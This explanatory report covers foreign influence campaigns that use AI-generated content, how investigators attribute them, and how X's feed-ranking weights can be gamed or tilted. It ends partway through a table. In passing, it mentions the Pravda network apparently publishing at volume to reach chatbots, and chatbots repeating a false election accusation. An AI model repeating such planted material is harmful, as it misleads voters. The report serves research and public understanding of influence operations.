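# Cross-border political influence through AI-driven platforms and the limits of national regulation

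## What cross-border political influence is and who can exert it

Cross-border political influence is the effect that people, companies or governments in one country have on the politics of another. Governments sought it long before the internet by broadcasting radio to foreign listeners and funding friendly parties. Much of it now passes through feeds and chatbots, which voters in most countries use for political information. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, own and adjust these feeds and chatbots.

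Shortly before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a voter in the capital, Chisinau, might have opened TikTok and seen a video accusing PAS, the governing pro-European party, of corruption. ByteDance, a company based in Beijing, runs the feed, and the person who posted the video might have been a Moldovan paid with Russian money. BBC News put an undercover reporter into a Russian-funded network of this kind, and *How Russian-funded fake news network aims to disrupt election in Europe* (Marocico and Mirodan, 2025) reported that it promised to pay participants to post pro-Russian propaganda and fake news. According to Radio Moldova, the rate was 3,000 lei (about $170) a month, sent through a sanctioned Russian state bank. The organisers also taught recruits to write posts with ChatGPT, an American company's product. For *Paid to post* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab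 (DFRLab), part of an American think tank, collected 28,708 posts from 253 inauthentic accounts, with about 55 million views between them.

### Three sources of influence

A video like that can reach the voter for three different reasons, which public debate tends to confuse because the viewer sees the same thing in each case. A foreign state may have paid for it. Someone who controls the platform may have changed the ranking to help one side, or the ranking software may have picked the video because angry videos keep people watching, while nobody at the company cared who won in Moldova. DFRLab's evidence concerns only the paid network and does not suggest that ByteDance took a side.

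Foreign interference is a covert or deceptive effort by a foreign state or its agents to affect an election. The Government of Canada's *Understanding foreign interference* uses a similar definition but adds coercion, such as threatening people over their political opinions. To establish interference, an investigator has to find both concealment and a link to a state, and the text of the posts rarely shows either. Many Moldovans dislike PAS for their own reasons, so the evidence of interference came from how the network was organised. According to DFRLab and the Moldovan newspaper Ziarul de Gardă, Russian-speaking "curators" assigned tasks through bots on the messaging app Telegram, held an audio call every night at eight, and collected links to published posts to calculate each person's pay. They deliberately misspelled hashtags to track how far a campaign had spread. When election officials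 refused to register several parties linked to the fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor, the curators told activists to remove mentions of Shor's bloc from their profiles and had some of them promote another party instead.

Without an undercover reporter, outsiders usually see much less. They can often detect coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts that work together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected, but finding out who paid for it is harder. Swed and Giemza, in *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*, mention 171 fake accounts, generated with ChatGPT, that promoted one party in Ghana's 2024 election. That pattern alone would not show whether the client was in Ghana or abroad. The Berlin-based group Democracy Reporting International, which monitored elections across the EU, found domestic manipulation and foreign interference increasingly intertwined. Its retrospective,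 *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025), also cautions against overestimating such operations, since their volume is limited.

Russia gets most of the attention, but actors in other countries also try to influence politics abroad. Swed and Giemza list India among the foreign actors that targeted diaspora communities during Canada's 2025 election. They also list a troll farm in the Philippines funded by Beijing. Allies can come under suspicion too. In August 2025, Denmark summoned the US envoy over an alleged American campaign to promote secession in Greenland.

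Owner steering is a change to ranking or model behaviour, made by those who control the service, that favours a political side. It does not require fake accounts or a foreign government. The platform most often suspected of it is Elon Musk's X (formerly Twitter), which Democracy Reporting International describes as "used by its owner as a campaign platform". In the 2024 European Parliament campaign, the posts by Germany's far-right party AfD that drew the most engagement included retweets of Musk and direct exchanges with him. This is good evidence that a very prominent foreigner took part in a German campaign, but no evidence that anyone altered the feed, because an account with such a large following would draw engagement under almost any ranking.

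Proof of steering would have to come from company documents, code, employee testimony, or a chatbot's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which users normally do not see). From outside, researchers can run a sock-puppet audit, in which they set up artificial accounts and record what the platform shows them. They can also look for a date after which one side's posts suddenly reach more people and the other side's do not. These tests can establish that a feed changed or leans one way, but they provide much weaker evidence of why. If a government secretly pressures a company to tilt its feed abroad, that is both owner steering and foreign interference, and many Western politicians have this worry about ByteDance.

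Some influence has no author in this sense. In the elections that Democracy Reporting International monitored between 2023 and 2025, far-right politicians generally drew the most engagement although they posted less often than others. Evidence from Poland suggests that this may have more to do with the tone of their posts than with favouritism towards their parties. In 2023, leaders of the far-right Confederation party posted innocuous material very often and got little response. In 2025, one of those leaders, Sławomir Mentzen, ran for president, attacked his opponents, and got far more engagement per post than the centrist who posted most. However, engagement figures combine the effects of audience preferences, the platform's ranking and fake accounts, and only an experiment that changes the ranking while holding the rest fixed can separate these effects.

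Chatbots can also affect voters abroad in ways their Californian developers did not intend. *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (Liberties, 2026) describes a test in which a civil-liberties organisation gave ChatGPT and Google's Gemini sets of beliefs that matched the positions of Hungarian parties, then asked for voting advice before the 2026 election. Neither gave reliable guidance. Democracy Reporting International found that chatbots made significantly more errors about elections in languages other than English, so voters in countries with smaller languages may get worse answers even when no campaign targets them.

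A borderline case is a company that learns its system favours one political side in another country and does nothing about it. This is not owner steering as defined above, because the company has not changed the system, but the effect becomes harder to call unintended the longer the company lets it continue.

### Why open speech by a foreigner is different

On 18 May 2025, the day of Romania's presidential runoff, Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, alleged that France had asked him to ban conservative voices in Romania. France's foreign intelligence service denied it. DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) explains that the election was a repeat because the Constitutional Court had annulled the 2024 vote over alleged Russian interference.

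Durov's timing was pointed, and the claim may have moved some votes. But he made it under his own name, so Romanians could see who was speaking and what interest he had, and the French could answer the same day. Most definitions separate influence from interference by whether it is open. The Kofi Annan Foundation cites an analysis for the EU in which foreign influence is "open and honest" and interference is "covert and/or deceptive". The distinction matters because exiles, foreign scholars, neighbouring governments and journalists can all tell voters useful things, which a rule against foreign opinions would keep from them. According to The Fulcrum, the US government cannot legally limit Americans' access to information, whatever its source, though it can expose a hidden foreign source and sometimes prosecute people who conceal their part.

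The openness test has gaps. A foreigner can lie under their own name, and if they are a private citizen acting for no state, the lie is not foreign interference, even if it closely resembles it. The test also does not account for power. Musk is engaging in speech when he posts in favour of a German party. If he had engineers push those posts into more feeds, that would be owner steering, but a German voter could not tell the difference from what appears on the screen.

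International law offers limited help because its rule against intervening in another state's affairs concerns coercive measures, and deceiving a voter with a fake account is not clearly coercion. The Hoover Institution notes that governments disagree about what the rule covers.

American official usage differs again. According to Hénin, the US National Intelligence Council uses "election influence" for both overt and covert efforts to affect an outcome, and "election interference" for the subset that attacks the technical side of voting, such as registration or counting. The Brennan Center's *Foreign Influence vs. Foreign Interference in Elections* (2026) also treats the two as distinct problems, and reports that experts agree there is no evidence of foreign interference in the 2020 presidential election. That finding does not cover covert propaganda, which a broader definition of "interference"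 would include.

### Feeds and chatbots

A recommender system is the software that selects and orders what each user sees in a feed. It starts with a pool of posts, some by accounts the user follows and some by strangers, and estimates how likely the user is to watch each one to the end, like it, reply to it or share it. It turns these estimates into a score, puts the highest-scoring posts at the top, and records what the user does next to inform later estimates. The organisers in Moldova targeted those signals directly by telling activists to like, share and comment on one another's posts, and by staging "flash mobs" in which everyone posted under the same hashtag at once.

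A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that developers train on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next and then train further to answer questions. The model writes a reply piece by piece, and the reply depends partly on the system prompt and on anything the chatbot finds if it searches the web first. Unlike a feed, which shows other people's posts, usually with a name attached to each, a chatbot gives the voter one answer and doesn't show the others it might have given.

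Companies increasingly build chatbots into their social media and messaging apps. On X, a user can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok replies publicly, and X's recommender system can spread the reply like any other post. Meta has put its assistant, Meta AI, inside WhatsApp, where private conversations have no ranked feed. People can ask it political questions in the same app they use to message their families. In both cases, one company controls the app where users receive a claim and the chatbot that explains it.

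### From production to vote

Material has to pass through several steps to change an election, and most of it fails at one of them. A person or a model produces it, and a recommender system ranks it or a chatbot delivers it. Voters see it, some of them believe it, and some of those vote differently or stay home as a result.

The figures from Moldova measure only views. The 28,708 posts drew some 55 million views, or about 1,900 each. Moldova has around 2.4 million inhabitants, so the total must include many repeat views, views from abroad, or both, and it presumably includes the network's own members watching one another's posts. The counts don't show how many undecided voters saw a video or what they thought of it. PAS kept its majority, which rules out a decisive success for the campaign, but PAS may still have lost votes because of it.

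Swed and Giemza also note that the campaigns hide their aims and that the most effective ones may escape detection altogether, so the known cases may not include them. Campaigns do not always aim to change votes. The Moldovan network also ran skewed opinion polls, which DFRLab thinks the organisers may have planned to use to dispute the result.

### Home country and target country

The target country is the one whose election is or may be influenced. The home country is where the company that controls the platform or AI model is based. For the voter in Chisinau, the target country is Moldova, TikTok's home country is China and ChatGPT's is the United States. Russia paid, but it is neither the target country nor a home country in this case.

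| Service | Who controls it | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Meta AI | Meta | United States |
| YouTube, Google Search, Gemini | Google | United States |
| X, Grok | Elon Musk, through xAI | United States |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | United States |
| Copilot | Microsoft | United States |
| TikTok (outside the United States) | ByteDance | China |
| Telegram | Pavel Durov | United Arab Emirates |

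A target country can pass laws for its own parties, broadcasters and voters, but the engineers who adjust a platform's feed, and their executives, mostly live under another government. The EU's Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms serving users in the EU, is the largest attempt to address this problem, but it does not cover Moldova, which is outside the EU. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even less tied to a home country because their developers no longer control how they are used.

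The distinction also matters when interpreting research. A change to X's ranking is a domestic matter for American voters but a cross-border one for Germans. An experiment on Americans using X can show how a ranking change affects people, but it does not show foreign influence.

### How many people use these services for politics

Feeds have by far the larger audience. Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found that social media and video networks are now the most widely used source of news, ahead of television and news organisations' own sites and apps.

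Chatbots are well behind, with 13% of US adults saying in February 2026 that they used them for news (Pew Research Center, 2026). Even fewer use them for a particular election. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) put the share at 8% of adults in October, about three weeks before the midterms. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of this group had looked for candidates' positions and 71% had checked something they had heard elsewhere. Forty per cent, or roughly 3% of all adults, had asked for suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. In May, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) had found that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, but people may not act on their plans, and registered voters are a more political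 group than adults at large.

Reported use is higher in Britain. In *How AI is shaping elections*, Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen (2026) surveyed 2,137 UK adults, of whom 20.3% said they used chatbots to find political information, compared with 9% in a 2024 study with a different sample. Only 4.5% of the adults in the newer survey had used AI to help decide whom to vote for, close to the American figure, though 14.1% were open to doing so. The British question was about political information in general, while the October US question was about one election, so the wording probably explains much of the gap between 20% and 8%.

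All these surveys rely on people noticing and remembering what they used, and people sometimes get AI answers without asking a chatbot. In the British survey, 24.6% said they got political information from AI Overview, the generated summary at the top of Google's search results, a larger share than named chatbots.

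## AI-generated material in foreign influence campaigns

Investigators now often find generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, in foreign influence campaigns such as the one in Moldova, where organisers taught recruits to write posts with ChatGPT. The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), examined 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation from 2025 and found AI use in 147 of them, or 27%, up from 41 incidents in 2024. Each incident counts equally, whether it involved a machine-translated article or a cloned voice, and however many views it received. The figures therefore show how common the tools have become in known campaigns, but not how many people saw the results.

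### What campaigns use AI for

In most documented cases, operators use models for routine work: translating articles, rewriting other outlets' stories with a political slant, and producing short comments in bulk. In February 2026, Tibetan exiles voted for the leadership of their administration in India. According to Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt* (2026), accounts in Spamouflage, a network linked to the Chinese state, published AI-written articles attacking candidates in English and Tibetan at the same time, while 103 coordinated accounts on X posted AI-generated cartoons of the candidates. Having to produce fluent Tibetan and custom illustrations used to be an obstacle for a campaign aimed at so few voters.

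Operators also use models to pass as someone else. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably staff of a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, who posed as immigrants, students, mothers and clerks living in America. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian operator who wrote articles for African news sites, many under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", a scholar who does not seem to exist. The operator sometimes told ChatGPT to avoid long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. In an article on a Ghanaian site, someone had deleted the dashes and left the sentences garbled.

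Influence campaigns have moved from generic synthetic voice-overs to audio and video that imitate particular people. EEAS found cloned voices in videos from two Russia-aligned networks, Operation Overload and Storm-1516. Darren Linvill, who studies propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that Storm-1516 typically films real actors and uses AI to give them other people's faces (*Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*, 2026).

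### Which costs fall

Russia's Internet Research Agency employed a team of 400 for its campaign around the 2016 US election and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Swed and Giemza expect a few people supervising AI agents to replace much of such a workforce, moving the cost "from salaries to software". This is plausible for writing, translation and illustration, but propagandists could already fill a website cheaply by copying. For *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI sampled 36 articles credited to experts at a fake think tank promoted from Russia and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts advertising the site.

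Finding an audience has not become easier in the same way. In February 2026, OpenAI banned a group of users who had used ChatGPT to write material for Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. Some of the posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. This was not an experiment, and the operators may have given their best posts to their most popular accounts, but AI authorship alone was not enough to attract readers.

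Campaigns also have to keep their accounts from being taken down. The Chinese company's staff used ChatGPT to polish internal reports, and much of one report covered making accounts look credible, anticipating enforcement by the platforms and having replacements ready. OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts. A much larger Chinese operation came to light because someone linked to law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit status reports on it. Those reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running on the operation's own machines. The user may have exaggerated to impress superiors, but if the numbers are roughly right, the operation still took hundreds of people even with AI.

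### DCWeekly before and after AI

The most detailed evidence on how AI changes a campaign's operations comes from DCWeekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet and credited its articles to invented journalists. Most of its content was filler that made the site look real. The operators mixed in fabricated stories, including one that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated the yacht story.

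Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected a nearly complete archive of the site for *Generative propaganda* and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day, the wording was original, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere. One article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The researchers could therefore compare the outlet before and after it adopted AI.

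Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline for a more conservative estimate. Instructions accidentally left in articles show that the operators also had the model score stories for importance and rewrite them in a tone cynical about NATO and the US government. However, the operators took more from Fox News and Russian state media after the switch, and may have made other changes that outsiders cannot see, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

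The range of subjects also seems to have widened, but the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate what share *p* of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is low when one topic dominates and high when an article is spread over many. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures how mixed the typical article was, and it could stay the same even if a site covered many more subjects.

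To test persuasiveness, the researchers drew ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults. The analysis included 880 participants, who rated their agreement with an article's main claim from 1 to 5, a measure largely taken from *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, an earlier experiment with GPT-3. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the site equally credible in both periods.

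AI gave the operators more articles with no detectable change in persuasiveness, though a test of only 20 articles could have missed a modest difference in either direction. People at other outlets had written the older articles, so the test compared AI rewriting with copied journalism and commentary, not with the work of Russian staff writers. Current models write far better than GPT-3 did, which might change the result. The survey also showed the articles to every participant, whereas a real campaign has to get people to open them.

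### Volume and audience in the main networks

Doppelganger imitates the websites of real news organisations such as *Der Spiegel* and *Le Point*. Operation Overload specialises in fake news videos, and Storm-1516 in staged accusations. Spamouflage consists of many clusters of accounts that praise China, attack its critics and rarely interact with anyone else. The table lists EEAS's 2025 findings on each.

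| Network | Who runs it | Output | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger | Social Design Agency and Struktura, both under EU sanctions | Stable or slightly down | Inflated view counts, no authentic engagement |
| Operation Overload | Unattributed, aligned with Russia | More than 700 videos, up to 20 a day | Shared almost only by its own accounts |
| Storm-1516 | Unattributed, aligned with Russia | Nearly double that of 2024; 453 websites | Typically 5,000 to 4 million views |
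| Spamouflage | Aligned with China | Accounts on more than 50 platforms | Little engagement from outside the network |

EEAS considers Storm-1516 the only network it tracks that gets real people to engage, yet the same report describes its AI videos as easy to recognise and limited in their engagement. Both descriptions could be true if a few videos collect most of the views. The network's distribution methods set it apart. In 2025 it relied increasingly on influencers under contract, and for the Moldovan election it obtained footage of polling stations offline, so the network with the largest audience also pays for things AI does not supply.

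The Pravda network publishes about 10,000 articles a day, but that volume is a particularly poor measure of its influence because the articles may be aimed at chatbots more than at readers.

### The American, Dutch and Hungarian elections

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account that was about a month old and had few followers posted two videos containing a false accusation of misconduct against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. NPR reports that 15 accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately, but the accusation spread more widely about 12 hours later, when three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. One of the three had solicited paid partnerships on X. The video received about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to the threat intelligence company Alethea. X then suspended the original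 account and one of the large ones, and the other two large accounts took down their posts.

In *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations), Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's centre on foreign influence, writes that more than 850,000 people viewed the video. That figure counts views, though, and like the Moldovan totals it probably includes repeat views and people who could not vote in the election. Brandt is more concerned that chatbots repeated the accusation the next morning, which gave it another way to reach voters.

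A fake newscast targeted a second Democratic Senate candidate, Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and misused the name and photograph of a former intern. Hany Farid, a deepfake expert at Dartmouth College, thought AI had probably played some part but called the video a "fairly low-tech fake", according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). X removed the first posts of both videos, but copies, some with hundreds of shares, were still online a week after the Talarico video appeared. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that US intelligence holds Russia responsible for a series of deepfakes in which celebrities urged Americans not to vote for Democrats.

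Researchers at the Dutch Hybrid Election Integrity Observatory found relatively little AI content in the Dutch election of October 2025, but some deepfake posts drew 23 times as much engagement as standard political posts, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). This figure describes posts that did exceptionally well, and the average AI post may have done no better than any other. It also does not separate foreign from domestic material, so it cannot be used to measure foreign influence.

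Domestic politicians use the same tools. In Germany's 2025 campaign, Democracy Reporting International found AI-generated content in about 7% of posts from AfD party accounts on Facebook and Instagram, a higher share than for any other party. During the same campaign, the EEAS observed Russian fake accounts sharing AI images of German landscapes beset by chaos and crime. A count of all AI images in an election therefore includes both foreign and domestic material, and the domestic material is usually lawful campaigning.

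Less is known about AI and foreign interference in Hungary's April 2026 election. In March, the EEAS listed Hungary among the countries likely to face Russian interference. *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), from the small outlet YAC News, includes Péter Magyar, who led the challenge to Viktor Orbán's government, among Storm-1516's earlier targets. The EEAS listing is a forecast, and the article establishes at most that an attack took place. Neither can be used to estimate how much AI material foreign campaigns spread in Hungary or how many Hungarians saw it.

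### How investigators link a campaign to a state

Investigators usually combine several kinds of evidence to trace a campaign to its source. Ownership records are among the strongest. They linked about a dozen seemingly independent news sites to a web address registered by a company that Chinese state broadcasters had set up. AI companies can also see how people use their products. OpenAI linked one set of accounts to China because the users wrote in Simplified Chinese, hid their location and used terms typical of the Chinese public security system, but it could not determine which institution they worked for.

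Language mistakes can also help show where a text came from. The fake think tank's website called Germany's former "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and some other Slavic languages, and hardly any German or English writer would use it, so OpenAI concluded that the text was probably a machine translation from a Slavic language.

In the Talarico case, researchers relied mostly on behaviour. The video resembled Storm-1516's earlier fake confessions, and accounts that spread it had spread the network's material before. This is good evidence that the same network was responsible, but it does not establish who directs the network. EEAS treats these questions separately. It first groups accounts, tools and habits that seem to belong to one operator, whose identity may remain unknown. It therefore calls Storm-1516 aligned with Russia but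 unattributed, while Linvill and several American research groups call its operators Russian. Of the 540 incidents in 2025, EEAS attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China. It left the other 65% unattributed, although they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

Contractors make it harder to identify a campaign's sponsor. EEAS found one group of fake X accounts boosting both Operation Overload and Spamouflage, probably because both had hired it. Shared accounts are therefore weak evidence of a shared sponsor, as are shared influencers who sell posts to any buyer. Intelligence agencies may have better evidence, such as intercepted messages, but the public can't check it. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the two members of Congress who described the classified findings on Russia in October 2026, were Democrats, and the videos attacked their party. However, independent researchers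 had reached a similar view of Storm-1516.

### How detection distorts the counts

Investigators can find campaigns only where they have access to data. In the EEAS data, 88% of the recorded posts and other items were on X. EEAS attributes this partly to the ease of creating fake accounts there, but also to better data access than most large platforms allow. A campaign confined to private WhatsApp groups would barely appear in the data. EEAS also does not monitor every region or language, and describes its data as a selective sample.

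Investigators often detect AI use because operators are careless. DCWeekly's operators left traces of their instructions in published articles, and those behind the Chinese news sites left image-generation prompts in file names. Operators who check their work are harder to catch, so the 27% probably understates AI use among the incidents EEAS examined. The growth from 41 cases to 147 may partly reflect investigators becoming better at spotting AI or looking for it more often. In the foreword to the report, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, calls the increase exponential, but two years of data are weak evidence for that.

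AI companies also see only part of a campaign. OpenAI can study what people do with ChatGPT, but one of its Russian users also used Google's Gemini, and the Chinese law-enforcement operation ran models on its own machines, where no company can monitor or ban it. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the operators apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI also has a stake in some of the cases it publishes. Its June 2026 report covered two campaigns that attacked American data centres, which it needs, and the company itself. OpenAI reported that neither campaign found much of an audience, so exaggeration is less of a concern than how it chooses which cases to publish.

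## How feeds rank political posts and who can tilt the ranking

A platform's recommender system largely determines how many strangers see a campaign's posts. X's system is the best documented, because the company has published much of the code behind its default feed, For You. Outsiders know about TikTok's system mostly from tests.

### From candidate posts to a feed

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces a single feed request through the code that X released in August 2026. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts by accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform for posts that might interest the user, based largely on the user's past reactions.

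A model then makes about sixty predictions of how this user would react to each candidate. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The model learns the probabilities from users' behaviour, but the weights are numbers in a settings file, which X's staff can change. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the main ones as they stood in August:

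| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a private message | 5 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The system then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, lowers the score of each additional post by the same author, and spaces out similar posts. It selects 50 posts, removes any that fail final safety and spam checks, and displays 35. The checks are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so a post can remain visible to its author's followers while hardly anyone else sees it. The code also contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, which keeps certain posts out of recommendations because of Brazilian electoral law. X can therefore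 apply one country's election rules within its global ranking system.

### How a provocative post wins

Suppose the system is scoring two politicians' posts for the same voter. One post thanks campaign volunteers and the other calls a rival a traitor. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are X's from August.

| Action | Weight | Thank-you post | Contribution | Accusation | Contribution |
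|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| **Score** | | | **0.063** | | **0.144** |

The accusation scores more than twice as high, although the voter is less than half as likely to like it. Nearly all of its score comes from replies, and a reply has the same weight whether the voter would agree or object. Even if the voter follows only the first politician, the discount for accounts the voter doesn't follow only reduces the accusation's score to 0.108.

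The negative weights provide some restraint. If the voter's chance of pressing "not interested" were 0.4% instead of 0.2%, the accusation's score would drop to 0.057, too low to rank first. But these weights penalise posts that people want to get rid of, and many people who dislike a political post would rather argue with it.

X's ranking weights apply to the predicted behaviour of one viewer, not to reports and likes that a post has already received. After the August release, many users divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X added a note to the code to correct them. According to Antipov, the average predicted probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a smaller weight on reports would have almost no effect.

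### What X has published and what Grok does

Twitter, as X was then called, first published ranking code in March 2023. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, described the code as heavily redacted and incomplete, but it did reveal that some accounts got special treatment. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that the system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, though the posts' reach may not have grown by the same factor. The company promised to keep the published code up to date, but Social Media Today reports that it never did.

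X published a replacement for its feed-ranking code in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the company said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, and Elon Musk promised monthly updates. The August release added the weights, the filters and the code X uses to train the model.

Grok's main role in the ranking is prediction. X describes Phoenix as a "Grok-based transformer", meaning it uses the same kind of neural network as the Grok chatbot. Phoenix uses a user's history of likes, replies and other actions to predict what the user will do next. Musk has called the ranking "purely AI" driven, which is true of the predictions but not of the weights applied to them.

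The weights also change often. Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that in December a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72, the fifth value for "not interested" since August. Grok now also labels posts that seem to fish for replies, and according to X's description of the label, the ranking does not count their predicted replies. Without those replies, the accusation in the example would score below zero. However, the final switch for this rule is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that it is on.

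Publishing the code therefore helps less than it might seem to. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann says earlier versions directly revealed preferences for Musk's posts, and calls the newer one less transparent than people might assume. A rule that favours one account is visible in the code, but finding a preference that a model has learned from its training data would take experiments on the trained model with real users' data.

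There is also no public proof that X runs the code it publishes. In July, Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that unnamed academics saw the code before the August release, but reading the code doesn't show whether the live system runs it.

### Where outsiders can push

The activists in Moldova who liked, shared and commented on one another's posts were trying to influence the predictions. This is harder than it looks, at least on X, because the published formula does not add up likes. According to Antipov, notes in the code indicate that a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, so fake accounts that only like one another's propaganda would mostly change what the system shows to other such accounts. To reach ordinary voters, a campaign needs accounts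 that behave like them, and the simplest way to get such accounts may be to pay real people.

Fake accounts could also exploit the boost X gives newcomers. Under the August settings, the system could lift a post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around sixteenth place in a stranger's feed. Mick reports that the limit has since risen to 50,000 followers and that early likes help determine which post gets this boost. If so, a few coordinated likes in the first hour could put a fake account's post in front of strangers, though it would probably spread no further unless some of them reacted.

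### Where owners can push

An owner has more options and needs no fake accounts. Changing a weight affects every post, so it helps one political side only to the extent that the sides post differently. Doubling the weight on replies, for example, would help whichever party's posts draw more of them. A multiplier for chosen accounts, like the one Twitter gave its subscribers, favors them directly. X's staff can also attach labels that limit who sees a post. One label, reserved for emergencies, puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. Every large platform needs such tools, and their existence is not evidence of misuse.

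The best data on whether the ranking favoured Musk come from February 2023, a few months after he bought the company. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) compared what real American users saw in the ranked feed with what they would have seen at the same moment in chronological order. Among 376 users, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, Musk's posts appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones. Posts from the US president's account, which came second in both, appeared in 74 chronological feeds and 68 ranked ones.

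Musk's account was also the one that most participants followed, so a system that predicts reactions might have promoted his posts without any special rule. But accounts that he replied to or retweeted also gained visibility. Right-leaning accounts gained more from the ranking than left-leaning ones, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for Musk's attention, the accounts' verification status and how agitating their posts were. Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that the ranking probably promoted accounts for their behaviour rather than their political views.

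That conclusion is reasonable for posting style but less so for Musk's attention. Musk chooses whom to retweet, often for political reasons, so controlling for his attention removes part of any influence he has over the feed from the estimate. But the rightward lean predates his ownership. Efstratiou and colleagues cite an experiment by Twitter staff and outside academics, published before the sale, which randomly assigned users to a chronological feed and found that ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources.

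### When nobody is pushing

Ranking by predicted reactions can favour divisive posts even when no one is trying to tilt it. An earlier analysis of the same 2023 feeds found that ranking showed users more emotional posts and more hostility towards the other political side, although users did not necessarily say they preferred these posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the newer system in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*. Stanford HAI, summarising their result in *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), writes that the algorithm "mistakes outrage for interest". Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reports that the effect differs by party, so a ranking objective that does not mention politics can still have uneven political results.

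### X before the German election

On 20 December 2024, two months before Germany's federal election, Musk wrote on X that "only the AfD can save Germany" and began promoting the party's leader, Alice Weidel. Engagement with her posts spiked. This led Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) to ask, in *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, whether a user who followed all parties equally would see a balanced feed.

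They created two artificial accounts that followed the same 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. From 3 to 31 January 2025, they saved the first 35 posts in each account's feeds every half hour. They then compared how often each party's politicians appeared in For You with how much those politicians had posted. The table gives the results for five parties.

| Party | Share of politicians' posts | Share of politicians' appearances in For You | Accounts followed, of those studied |
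|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 15.2% | 37.9% | 8 of 67 |
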